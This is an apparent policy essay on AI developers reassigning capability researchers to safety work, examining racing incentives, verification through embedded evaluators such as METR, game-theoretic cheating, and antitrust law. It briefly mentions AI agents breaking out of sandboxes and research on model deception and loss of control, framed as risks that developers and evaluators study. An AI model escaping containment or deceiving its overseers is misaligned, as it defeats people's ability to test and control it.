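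The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered 20% of only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Its share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold, the share would have fallen to 2%.

OpenAI made the pledge during the longest lead that any model has held on Epoch's index, when sparing computing power should have been easiest. Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4 by the time Leike left, so competition may have made the pledge harder to keep. But if the team was short of computing power even during the lead, competition can't fully explain the shortage. Products and new models also use computing power that could go to safety research, however far behind a company's rivals are.

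Anthropic weakened its commitment in a different way in February 2026, when it replaced its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards with a narrower promise. Under the revised policy, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". That condition makes the lost-ground argument company policy, since Anthropic won't keep waiting if doing so would give the lead to someone else.

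When the typical model spends seven weeks at the top, a developer can nearly always conclude that its lead is too small to count as "significant". A developer in second place has no lead, so the sentence doesn't require it to delay. If every developer adopted the same rule, it would require at most one of them to delay at any time, and possibly none.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as giving a similar reason. He takes it to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the other pacing measures would work only if they covered the whole industry. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in comments on the February revision that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety.

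Anthropic's next actions don't fit neatly with either account. It moved product engineers to security that spring, and in November it delayed pretraining without a matching commitment from any rival. Anthropic redeployed staff even after loosening its policy, while OpenAI apparently didn't keep a much more specific promise. Written commitments seem to be a poor guide to whether a developer under pressure will do more or less than it promised, which leaves anyone who has to rely on Anthropic's judgement with little assurance about what it will do next time.

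### Pressure from investors

Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. The February revision came more than three months before the June filing, so the share sale explains it at most in part. By the autumn, though, Anthropic had large bills and was under pressure to show investors growth.

Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and to pay SpaceX, also a rival, up to $120.5 billion under agreements that run into 2029. The SpaceX agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, Hindustan Times reports. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would still owe this money if moving staff to safety slowed its sales.

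However, Anthropic wasn't short of money. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz attributes this to revaluing notes as the company's shares rose. Cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the full SpaceX bill for about three and a half years. A delay of a few months might disappoint investors but wouldn't bankrupt the company.

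Investors also have limited power to stop managers from redeploying staff. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Shareholders who dislike a redeployment can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or attract staff with stock.

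Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that this could hurt its business. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company wanted investors' money for a race towards more autonomous AI despite admitting this risk. An investor who believes the warning has a financial reason to want some staff moved to safety, even if the company loses a quarter's growth.

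### Spending a lead

A developer that is well ahead can give up some of its lead and still be first. If it is four months ahead and redeployment delays it by two, it keeps a two-month lead and has used the other two months to make its models safer. Anthropic's weakened policy allows for this. A developer can also slow some work and stay in the race. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training and were reportedly still working on more powerful models, according to Fortune (2026).

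A developer that is already behind has no lead to give up. It may lose revenue and staff by moving people to safety work, but the most capable system was already likely to come from someone else. The argument is most persuasive when a developer leads a much more reckless rival by a few weeks, which can occur but isn't true of every developer at all times.

Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that developers invest so little in safety that shifting resources to it would be "selfishly good" for them. He thinks that even if raw capabilities advanced a bit more slowly, safer models would be used more widely and sell better. He adds that a developer could shift too much, but that in practice none will. He gives no figures, and his claim is most plausible for the first people moved to safety, whose work customers are most likely to notice.

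The claim that a rival would do worse is hard to disprove, and developers can use it to excuse almost any pace of development. They can make it whether the danger is small or enormous, and each can make it about the others, although they can't all be the most careful. A developer that makes this argument sincerely should be able to say how large a lead, or how serious a danger, would persuade it to slow down.

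Some of the developers' staff doubt that the companies differ enough to justify racing. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His departure, which Axios reported alongside the other two statements, also shows that a developer can lose staff by racing.

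Developers are partly responsible for the pressure they describe. Tegmark told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits. A developer's complaint that its rivals leave it no choice is less convincing when it opposes a rule that would also bind those rivals.

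OpenAI's Charter, its statement of founding principles, describes another way out of a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the clause in discussing safety as a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma. A runner-up that trusted the leader could act alone on such a promise. But the clause doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is careful enough, and a developer convinced that all its rivals would be less careful has no reason to stop competing with any of them.

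## The view that developers should redeploy together

A developer that moves staff to safety alone must consider whether the rivals that might overtake it are careful enough. This matters much less if those rivals move staff at the same time. Suppose two developers are two months apart and the shift delays each by six weeks. Afterwards they are still two months apart, neither has gained an advantage in features that could win the other's customers, and both have safer models.

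In the earlier invented example of a race to build the first truly dangerous system, developer A lowered the total risk only from 24% to 22.5% by redeploying alone, because it became less likely to be first. If developer B also redeploys and cuts its own risk from 30% to 25%, A keeps its 60% chance of being first, and the total risk falls to 19%.

Amodei makes a similar argument for pacing in general, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This holds only if each developer gives up about as much as its rivals do. A company with 300 capability researchers loses far more by moving 50 of them than a company with 2,000 does, so an agreement to move equal numbers of researchers would leave the smaller company worse off.

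### Amodei's three steps

The reassignments and pauses in Anthropic's August post were all examples of pacing within a company. For pacing across the field, which is meant to guard against a race to the bottom, Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable and effective mechanism.

Amodei proposed one twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

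Amodei's first step is for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR. The evaluators would check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any pacing commitment, and he compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

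The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a capability checkpoint. Once a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain rate, its developer would need specified alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. Developers could also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training they run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei expects some of this to need government support, possibly including an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

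In the third step, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones, especially China's. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that the only step Anthropic had promised to take alone was the first, which lets outsiders inspect the company but doesn't slow it down. The objection was fair in September, but Anthropic has since delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals.

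The three steps cover pace and oversight, but not how many people a developer should have working on safety or where those people should come from. A developer could follow all three without reassigning any capability researchers.

### What has happened since September

Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't propose a policy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, but according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, only Altman added a commitment.

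Anthropic has gone furthest with the first step. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* appeared a few days later.

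There has been less progress on the second step. In September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had spent several weeks discussing how to coordinate on safety, so the talks probably began before Amodei's essay. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable, they seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down. That would explain why Lehane thought the talks needed no antitrust waiver. Neither Meta nor Musk's SpaceX was among the companies he named.

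Google doesn't appear to have slowed its releases. It launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals. A release schedule is a poor measure of research speed, but this one gives rivals little reason to think Hassabis's support changed much.

On the third step, the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay, but a hotline falls far short of a limit on research.

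In the same essay, Amodei discussed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing by itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, besides the six-week delay, Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on the capabilities of later models. During those two weeks, staff can still use the company's most capable model for safety work, which is a small redeployment of AI labour.

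### What a staffing commitment would need

If developers only agree to train or release models more slowly, their capability researchers can keep working and save up improvements until the limit ends. Moving those researchers to safety work would reduce the amount of capability research, but it would not limit what the remaining researchers achieve. The two measures would work better together.

A staffing commitment has to start from a headcount on a particular date. Suppose a developer with 1,000 capability researchers promises to move 10% of them. If the count takes place when the agreement begins, the developer can first hire or relabel people until it has 1,110, then move 111 and still have 999. Counting from a past date prevents this, and capping the number who remain prevents the developer from hiring replacements later.

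The baseline date also determines who gets credit for acting early. With a baseline of 1 October, the people Anthropic moved in November 2026 would count towards its share. With a baseline of 1 January, they would not, and Anthropic would have to move more people from a smaller pool. A developer that expects the later date has a reason to wait until negotiations end before moving anyone, so talks about joint redeployment could delay unilateral redeployment.

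The agreement must also define safety work. Some of the engineers Anthropic reassigned in the spring went to reliability, which a developer has commercial reasons to improve even if it doesn't care about catastrophe. Participants could draw up a list of eligible projects. They could also count research only if a developer shares the results with the others. This would discourage developers from passing off capability research as safety work, because their rivals would benefit from it. Security work would need an exception to the sharing rule, because the details of a company's defences are useful to attackers.

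Exit criteria are harder to set jointly than within one company. If each developer judges for itself when its teams have finished, the first to send them back to their previous work gets a head start. If everyone waits for the slowest, one participant can delay the rest. A sensible compromise would be a minimum term for everyone, after which an outside assessor confirms that each team has met its criteria.

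Those criteria could cover completed tasks, such as recertifying every training environment, or how the models behave. Tasks are easier to check than behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the specific settings of the tests. But a developer can complete every task and still have a dangerous model.

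Participants also need a response to cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, each developer got 3 if both redeployed and 2 if both raced, and one that raced alone got 4. Suppose they play that game every month, and each returns to racing for good once it discovers the other has cheated. Let *δ* be how much a developer values next month's payoff relative to this month's, and let *k* be the number of months before the other notices the cheating.

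Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating is worth 4 a month for *k* months and 2 a month from then on, which adds up to (4 − 2*δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*). Cheating is therefore worth more whenever *δ*ᵏ is below one half. When *δ* is 0.9, a developer gains by cheating if it can go undetected for seven months, but not if its rival finds out after six.

The threat is weaker if a developer thinks it could cheat and win the race outright before anyone notices, because it has little reason to care about later months. Carrying out the threat would also undo the safety work the agreement was meant to secure. Participants might prefer to start with a milder penalty, such as naming the developer that cheated or cutting it off from shared research.

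### Checking who works on what

Some developers have said they would act if others did. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company that expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner". This reasoning fits the assurance game, in which redeploying is worthwhile if the rival is likely enough to do it too. However, it is hard to verify that a rival has redeployed its staff.

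A manager can change a researcher's title from pretraining to alignment without changing her work. Developers might also keep one set of documents for the agreement and another for themselves. Thezvi accuses Anthropic of something similar because it wrote one safety framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and kept a separate policy that he regards as the real one.

Even honest managers will disagree about which jobs count as safety work. Repairing faulty training environments serves both safety and capability, and teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. If an agreement counts all such work as safety, developers can comply while changing very little. Counting none of it would exclude much of what alignment researchers do.

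AI agents make a headcount even less informative. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents at Anthropic worked six hours for each hour an employee worked. At that rate, when 100 capability researchers each work one hour, they and their agents do 700 hours of work in total. If the developer moves 30 researchers to safety, the remaining 70 can keep the total at 700 by each running nine hours of agent work instead of six. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's, but the example shows how a headcount could fall by 30% while the amount of capability research hardly changed.

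The extra agents would show up in the use of computing power. Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of chips in big data centres. Suppliers bill for the chips, and the software that manages them normally records which jobs ran on them. An inspector with access to those records could estimate the developer's research share, the fraction of its computing power that it uses for capability research. The inspector would still have to decide what each job was for, but a large training run is much harder to relabel than an employee.

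Observers outside the company largely lack this advantage. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The article adds that Amodei himself concedes limits on inputs may be "gameable". For example, a developer with better algorithms gets more capability from the same computing power.

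OpenAI has proposed measuring results instead. In November it published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and suggested using the figures for pacing, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. The measure works whether people or agents made the improvement, but it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Developers' figures are also comparable only if they test their models on the same text in the same way.

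Embedded evaluators could examine all this evidence together. METR could draw on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey on model use even before it had staff inside Anthropic, according to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR now wants developers to allow private interviews with staff. These would be especially useful for checking a staffing commitment, because employees generally know whether their work has changed.

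A few interviews would help considerably in checking whether a developer has moved its staff. Suppose a developer says it has moved 100 people to safety, but 20 of them are still doing their old capability work. An evaluator who interviews ten of the 100 at random has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20. The method depends on honest answers and a clear definition of safety work.

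It also partly answers an objection from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. They probably can't review every model and training run, but checking whether 100 people have changed jobs is a much smaller task.

In a joint agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to trust the other's evaluators. Each company currently chooses its own. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, for the first phase of Accenture's work. METR takes no money from the big developers but receives free access to their models, and critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that it is independent of Anthropic.

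The developers fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. No single team could then compare the participants, but each could still report whether its company had kept to the agreed headcount and research share. Such a report would reveal little about how the company builds its models. If each developer also had to approve the evaluators at the others, it would have less reason to doubt their reports.

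### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement doesn't need to include every AI company. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argued in May that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were in the lead. A commitment by those two would have covered most of the frontier at the time. Google's releases that autumn suggest that it would also have to join.

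A company outside the agreement could also hire the researchers who least want to be reassigned. A capability researcher at Anthropic who has no interest in security work could move to Meta and continue as before. The agreement would then slow its members more than they planned and speed up a company that hadn't joined.

How long the members can slow down before outsiders catch up depends on how far behind the outsiders are. If the members work at three quarters of their usual speed, they lose one month of their lead every four months. Given the average gaps Epoch AI reports, the best open-weight models would catch up after 16 months and the best Chinese models after 28. A three-month redeployment would shorten the members' lead by only about three weeks. These figures hold only if the outsiders' speed doesn't change, and outsiders that learn partly by copying the leaders' models might slow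 down too.

Open-weight models pose a further problem, because a developer can't recall one after people have downloaded it. However, some safety work also protects people from models built outside the agreement. For example, engineers who learn to find and repair software vulnerabilities reduce the harm that any hostile model can do. Amodei argues that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

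Amodei's own main reservation is about China. The Indian Express reports that he doesn't want American companies to slow down unilaterally while Chinese developers are free to continue. He favours tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against the copying of American models. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years could make it easier for both sides to negotiate limits later. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power.

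The New Indian Express objects that Amodei is asking America both to slow down and to pull further ahead. It cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut. Giving Beijing evidence about accidents may therefore do more for an eventual agreement than export controls, although the controls could allow more time to reach one. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, Alberto reports.

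The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends borrowing from arms control, where rivals that don't trust each other have long verified each other's compliance. That history suggests that staff commitments are a bad place to start with China. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, and a researcher's job is at least as hard to observe from abroad. Joint testing of models before release would be easier to check.

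A shorter lead over Chinese developers is therefore more a reason to make a joint redeployment short, and perhaps to repeat it, than to reject it. An agreement among the leading American companies would still remove the pressure they put on one another, which is more immediate.

### One plan for everyone

If every developer moves its staff to the same safety projects, they may all miss the same danger. Suppose each method of checking models has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. The chance that four developers all miss it is less than 1% if they use four independent methods, but still 30% if they all use the same one. Real methods aren't fully independent, since researchers read the same papers and move between companies, but a common plan would increase the overlap.

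Developers can reduce this danger by agreeing on how much safety work to do but not on how to do it. One might concentrate on monitoring, another on studying what happens inside models, and they could test each other's methods. However, this makes their efforts harder to compare, and a developer could choose the approach that helps its products most.

The agreed amount could also become the most that any developer does. Companies negotiating a shared number will tend towards one that the least willing participant accepts, and a developer that would have moved 200 people may then move only 100. Amodei wants federal AI legislation to set a minimum that states can exceed, and a staffing commitment should work the same way. However, a developer that goes well beyond the minimum is again redeploying partly alone, and it loses ground to participants that do only what they promised.

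## How antitrust law treats a joint redeployment

A joint redeployment would be more effective if the companies agreed on a headcount, a cap on the remaining capability researchers and a penalty for cheating, but antitrust law may forbid such agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for coordinated pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

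*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Antitrust law therefore leaves developers free to redeploy staff alone, though many of them say that option isn't viable.

### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this to ban only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

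Under antitrust law, an agreement can be unwritten and unenforceable. Two executives make one if they assure each other by phone that they will both move a fifth of their researchers. Parallel behaviour alone is not an agreement. If OpenAI delays a training run because it read that Anthropic had delayed one, each company has still made its own decision. Courts infer an agreement from parallel behaviour only if there is further evidence, such as private meetings, or decisions that would have hurt each company unless it knew its rivals would do the same.

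That last kind of evidence is a problem for AI developers because many of their staff have said publicly that a company can't easily slow down alone. If a developer says this and then slows down in the same month as its rivals, a plaintiff can argue that it must have known they would slow down too. Huamani reports that the subscribers already cite the July letter, which mentions competitive pressure, as a sign that coordination began before Amodei's essay.

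Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them whatever their motives or effects. These include price fixing, dividing up customers and bare agreements to restrict output. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition. The companies can respond with benefits to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, so Holland & Knight considers the choice between the two tests decisive for pacing agreements.

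The ancillary restraints doctrine often settles that choice. If competitors work together on a legitimate project, courts will tolerate a restriction that is secondary to the project and reasonably necessary for it. Two developers that set up a joint laboratory could promise not to withdraw their staff for six months, because the laboratory couldn't function if people kept leaving, but they couldn't use it to justify limiting all their other research.

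### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Court accepted that this might sometimes happen, but held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It said that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

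That ruling defeats the simplest argument for joint pacing, which is that competition over capability is too dangerous. An unnamed expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the ruling arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

Developers could still argue that an agreement improves competition. If joint testing produces agents that customers trust enough to buy, the result is a better product, a benefit that courts consider. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them.

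Lawrence's argument makes economic sense, since a catastrophe could destroy the whole market. But it would be hard to prove in court, because the companies would need evidence about a disaster that hadn't happened and about how much their agreement had reduced the risk. The doctrine also requires the restriction to serve a larger project, and an agreement only to slow down doesn't serve one.

Carmakers have twice faced antitrust action over joint work on pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American manufacturers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had used a joint programme on exhaust controls to hold one another back, for example by agreeing not to install equipment before a common date. The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, under a consent decree that barred such agreements. A consent decree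 is a court-approved settlement, so it sets no precedent.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. But they agreed on the size of the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid, among other things, which assured each company that the others would not compete by making a cleaner car. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

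Both cases were about companies limiting an improvement that would have benefited the public. A redeployment agreement would require more safety work, so the comparison is imperfect, but it becomes much closer if the agreed minimum turns into a maximum. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former deputy head of the antitrust division, warns in Clubic's article that a joint agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to charges of quality-fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. A developer that agreed with its rivals to move fewer people to safety than it had planned would risk that charge.

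### Six arrangements, from least to most exposed

No court appears to have ruled on an agreement about AI safety staff, so any ranking of the legal risks is partly guesswork.

| Arrangement | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer announces a redeployment that it decided on alone | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Developers share safety findings | Low | The information is technical and improves everyone's products |
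| Developers second staff to a joint safety team | Low to moderate | The collaboration is real, but staff may learn rivals' plans |
| Developers agree on a minimum share of staff for safety | Moderate to high | Rivals jointly decide how to use their workforces, though each can still grow |
| Developers agree to cap capability staff or pace | High | A court may treat the cap as a restriction on output |
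| Developers agree not to hire one another's redeployed researchers | Very high | The agreement suppresses competition for workers and can be a crime |

Anthropic's redeployment in November was lawful under Section 1 as long as the company decided on it alone, and would still be lawful if OpenAI copied it. A developer can protect itself further by recording when and why it made the decision.

Anthropic could tell its rivals how it detects faulty training environments, or OpenAI could describe a better way to contain agents during tests. Mondaq compares sharing such safety findings to sharing information about cyberattacks, and treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment as riskier under antitrust law. But a safety finding about an unreleased model can reveal what the model does and roughly when it will be ready. In their 2025 joint evaluation, OpenAI and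 Anthropic tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says fear of regulators may have been one reason.

A group that shares information can also harm companies it leaves out. Anthropic gave the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure, exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, cites an analysis arguing that this exclusive access could violate Section 1. Developers can avoid most of the problem by publishing their findings or offering them to smaller companies on the same terms.

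A joint safety team would take some people away from capability research, but any slowdown would be a side effect of a real project. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks developers should have presented their plans this way. He says that calling for a slowdown has put them in a difficult position, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output.

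The greater risk is what the seconded researchers learn. If two developers each send 30 people to a joint team for six months, those people will learn a lot about how the other company trains its models, and perhaps when its next model is due. The team would need a narrow project and clear rules about what its members can discuss. Each developer should also decide for itself how many people to send.

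Antitrust risk rises once developers agree on staffing levels. Suppose they promise that at least 20% of their technical staff will do safety work. A company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 100 work on safety, can comply by moving another 100. It can also hire 125 safety staff, which gives it 225 out of 1,125, and leave its other 900 people where they are. The developers could therefore argue that they had agreed on a quality standard and hadn't restricted output. A court might well apply the rule of reason on that basis, especially if an independent standards body had written the requirement. But the developers would still have jointly decided how to use their most valuable employees.

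Developers could make a joint redeployment harder to evade by capping the number of people who remain in capability research, or by limiting each company's research share. Such a commitment would also be harder to defend in court. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but he also thinks a court could readily treat it as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict output.

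Developers could still argue that researchers are an input, and that AI agents can keep output up when the number of researchers falls. They would probably be reluctant to argue this, since it implies that the cap doesn't work. They could also cite a 1984 case about televised college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit in that case because sports teams have to cooperate to produce a league at all, but it still struck the limit down.

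AI developers that redeploy staff together could violate antitrust law if they promise not to hire one another's redeployed researchers. Suppose Anthropic moves a researcher from pretraining to security, and she would rather do pretraining at Google. If Google has promised not to hire her, Anthropic is more likely to keep her in security, but she loses a job offer and probably a raise. In 2010 Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies settled Justice Department charges over promises not to recruit one another's staff, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. Since 2016 the department has warned that it may prosecute such promises as crimes when they don't serve a legitimate collaboration.

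A promise that covered only the members of a joint safety team, and only while they worked on it, would have a much better chance under antitrust law. A developer can also try to keep its reassigned researchers by paying them more, which requires no agreement with rivals.

### Public offers to redeploy if rivals do

A developer might announce that it will move 10% of its capability researchers if its rivals do the same. In the assurance game, such an offer could persuade everyone to redeploy. Legally, it falls somewhere between an independent announcement and an agreement.

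An offer that nobody accepts doesn't violate Section 1. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts for newspapers, settled a case the FTC brought in 2006 after the company used a conference call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival.

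If rivals accept an invitation to coordinate, an agreement may exist even if nobody has met in private. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that film distributors who knowingly joined a plan after being invited could be conspirators without a prior agreement with one another. The subscribers suing the AI developers describe a similar sequence. They cite Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and later public endorsements by executives of competing developers, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

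The subscribers' evidence looks thin so far, since the only firm promise among those endorsements, Altman's on embedded evaluators, doesn't limit what OpenAI can build. They would have a stronger case if developers had agreed on a numerical limit with a start date. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. According to The Legal 500, a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed.

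OpenAI's Charter contains an older conditional offer to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing might count as a unilateral act on its own. But OpenAI can't assist a rival without the rival's consent, so carrying out the clause might create an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Passing promises through an outside evaluator wouldn't necessarily remove the antitrust risk. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit that accused Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. Each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were giving the software nonpublic data. According to The Legal 500, the appeals court that covers California had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier, so the law is unsettled. An evaluator that tells each developer how many researchers its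 rivals have moved could expose them all to a similar claim. Reporting only whether each company has kept its own published commitment would reveal much less.

A developer can also act without making an offer. It could move staff to safety work for three months, publish what they achieved, and say that it will then decide alone whether to continue. This signal is weaker than a conditional offer because rivals that follow get no promise in return, but it carries far less legal risk.

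### Existing protection

Congress has given joint research some protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the venture has notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. If a court found that an arrangement had cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $600 million, and notification would spare the companies another $1.2 billion in damages.

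A joint safety team fits this law well, but a cap on capability research doesn't, because the law excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes most promises that limit members' research outside the venture, unless the venture needs them to protect its secrets. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the law to allow temporary output restrictions, subject to review, when they are linked to specific dangers such as a newly discovered capability.

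Developers with a definite plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither binds private plaintiffs or state governments, although Mondaq notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive. The process is also little help to developers that haven't yet decided what to agree on.

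Sharing information about attacks carries less antitrust risk. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2015, Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. A developer could reasonably rely on these precedents to warn its rivals about a way that agents break out of a sandbox. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about development pace or release timing.

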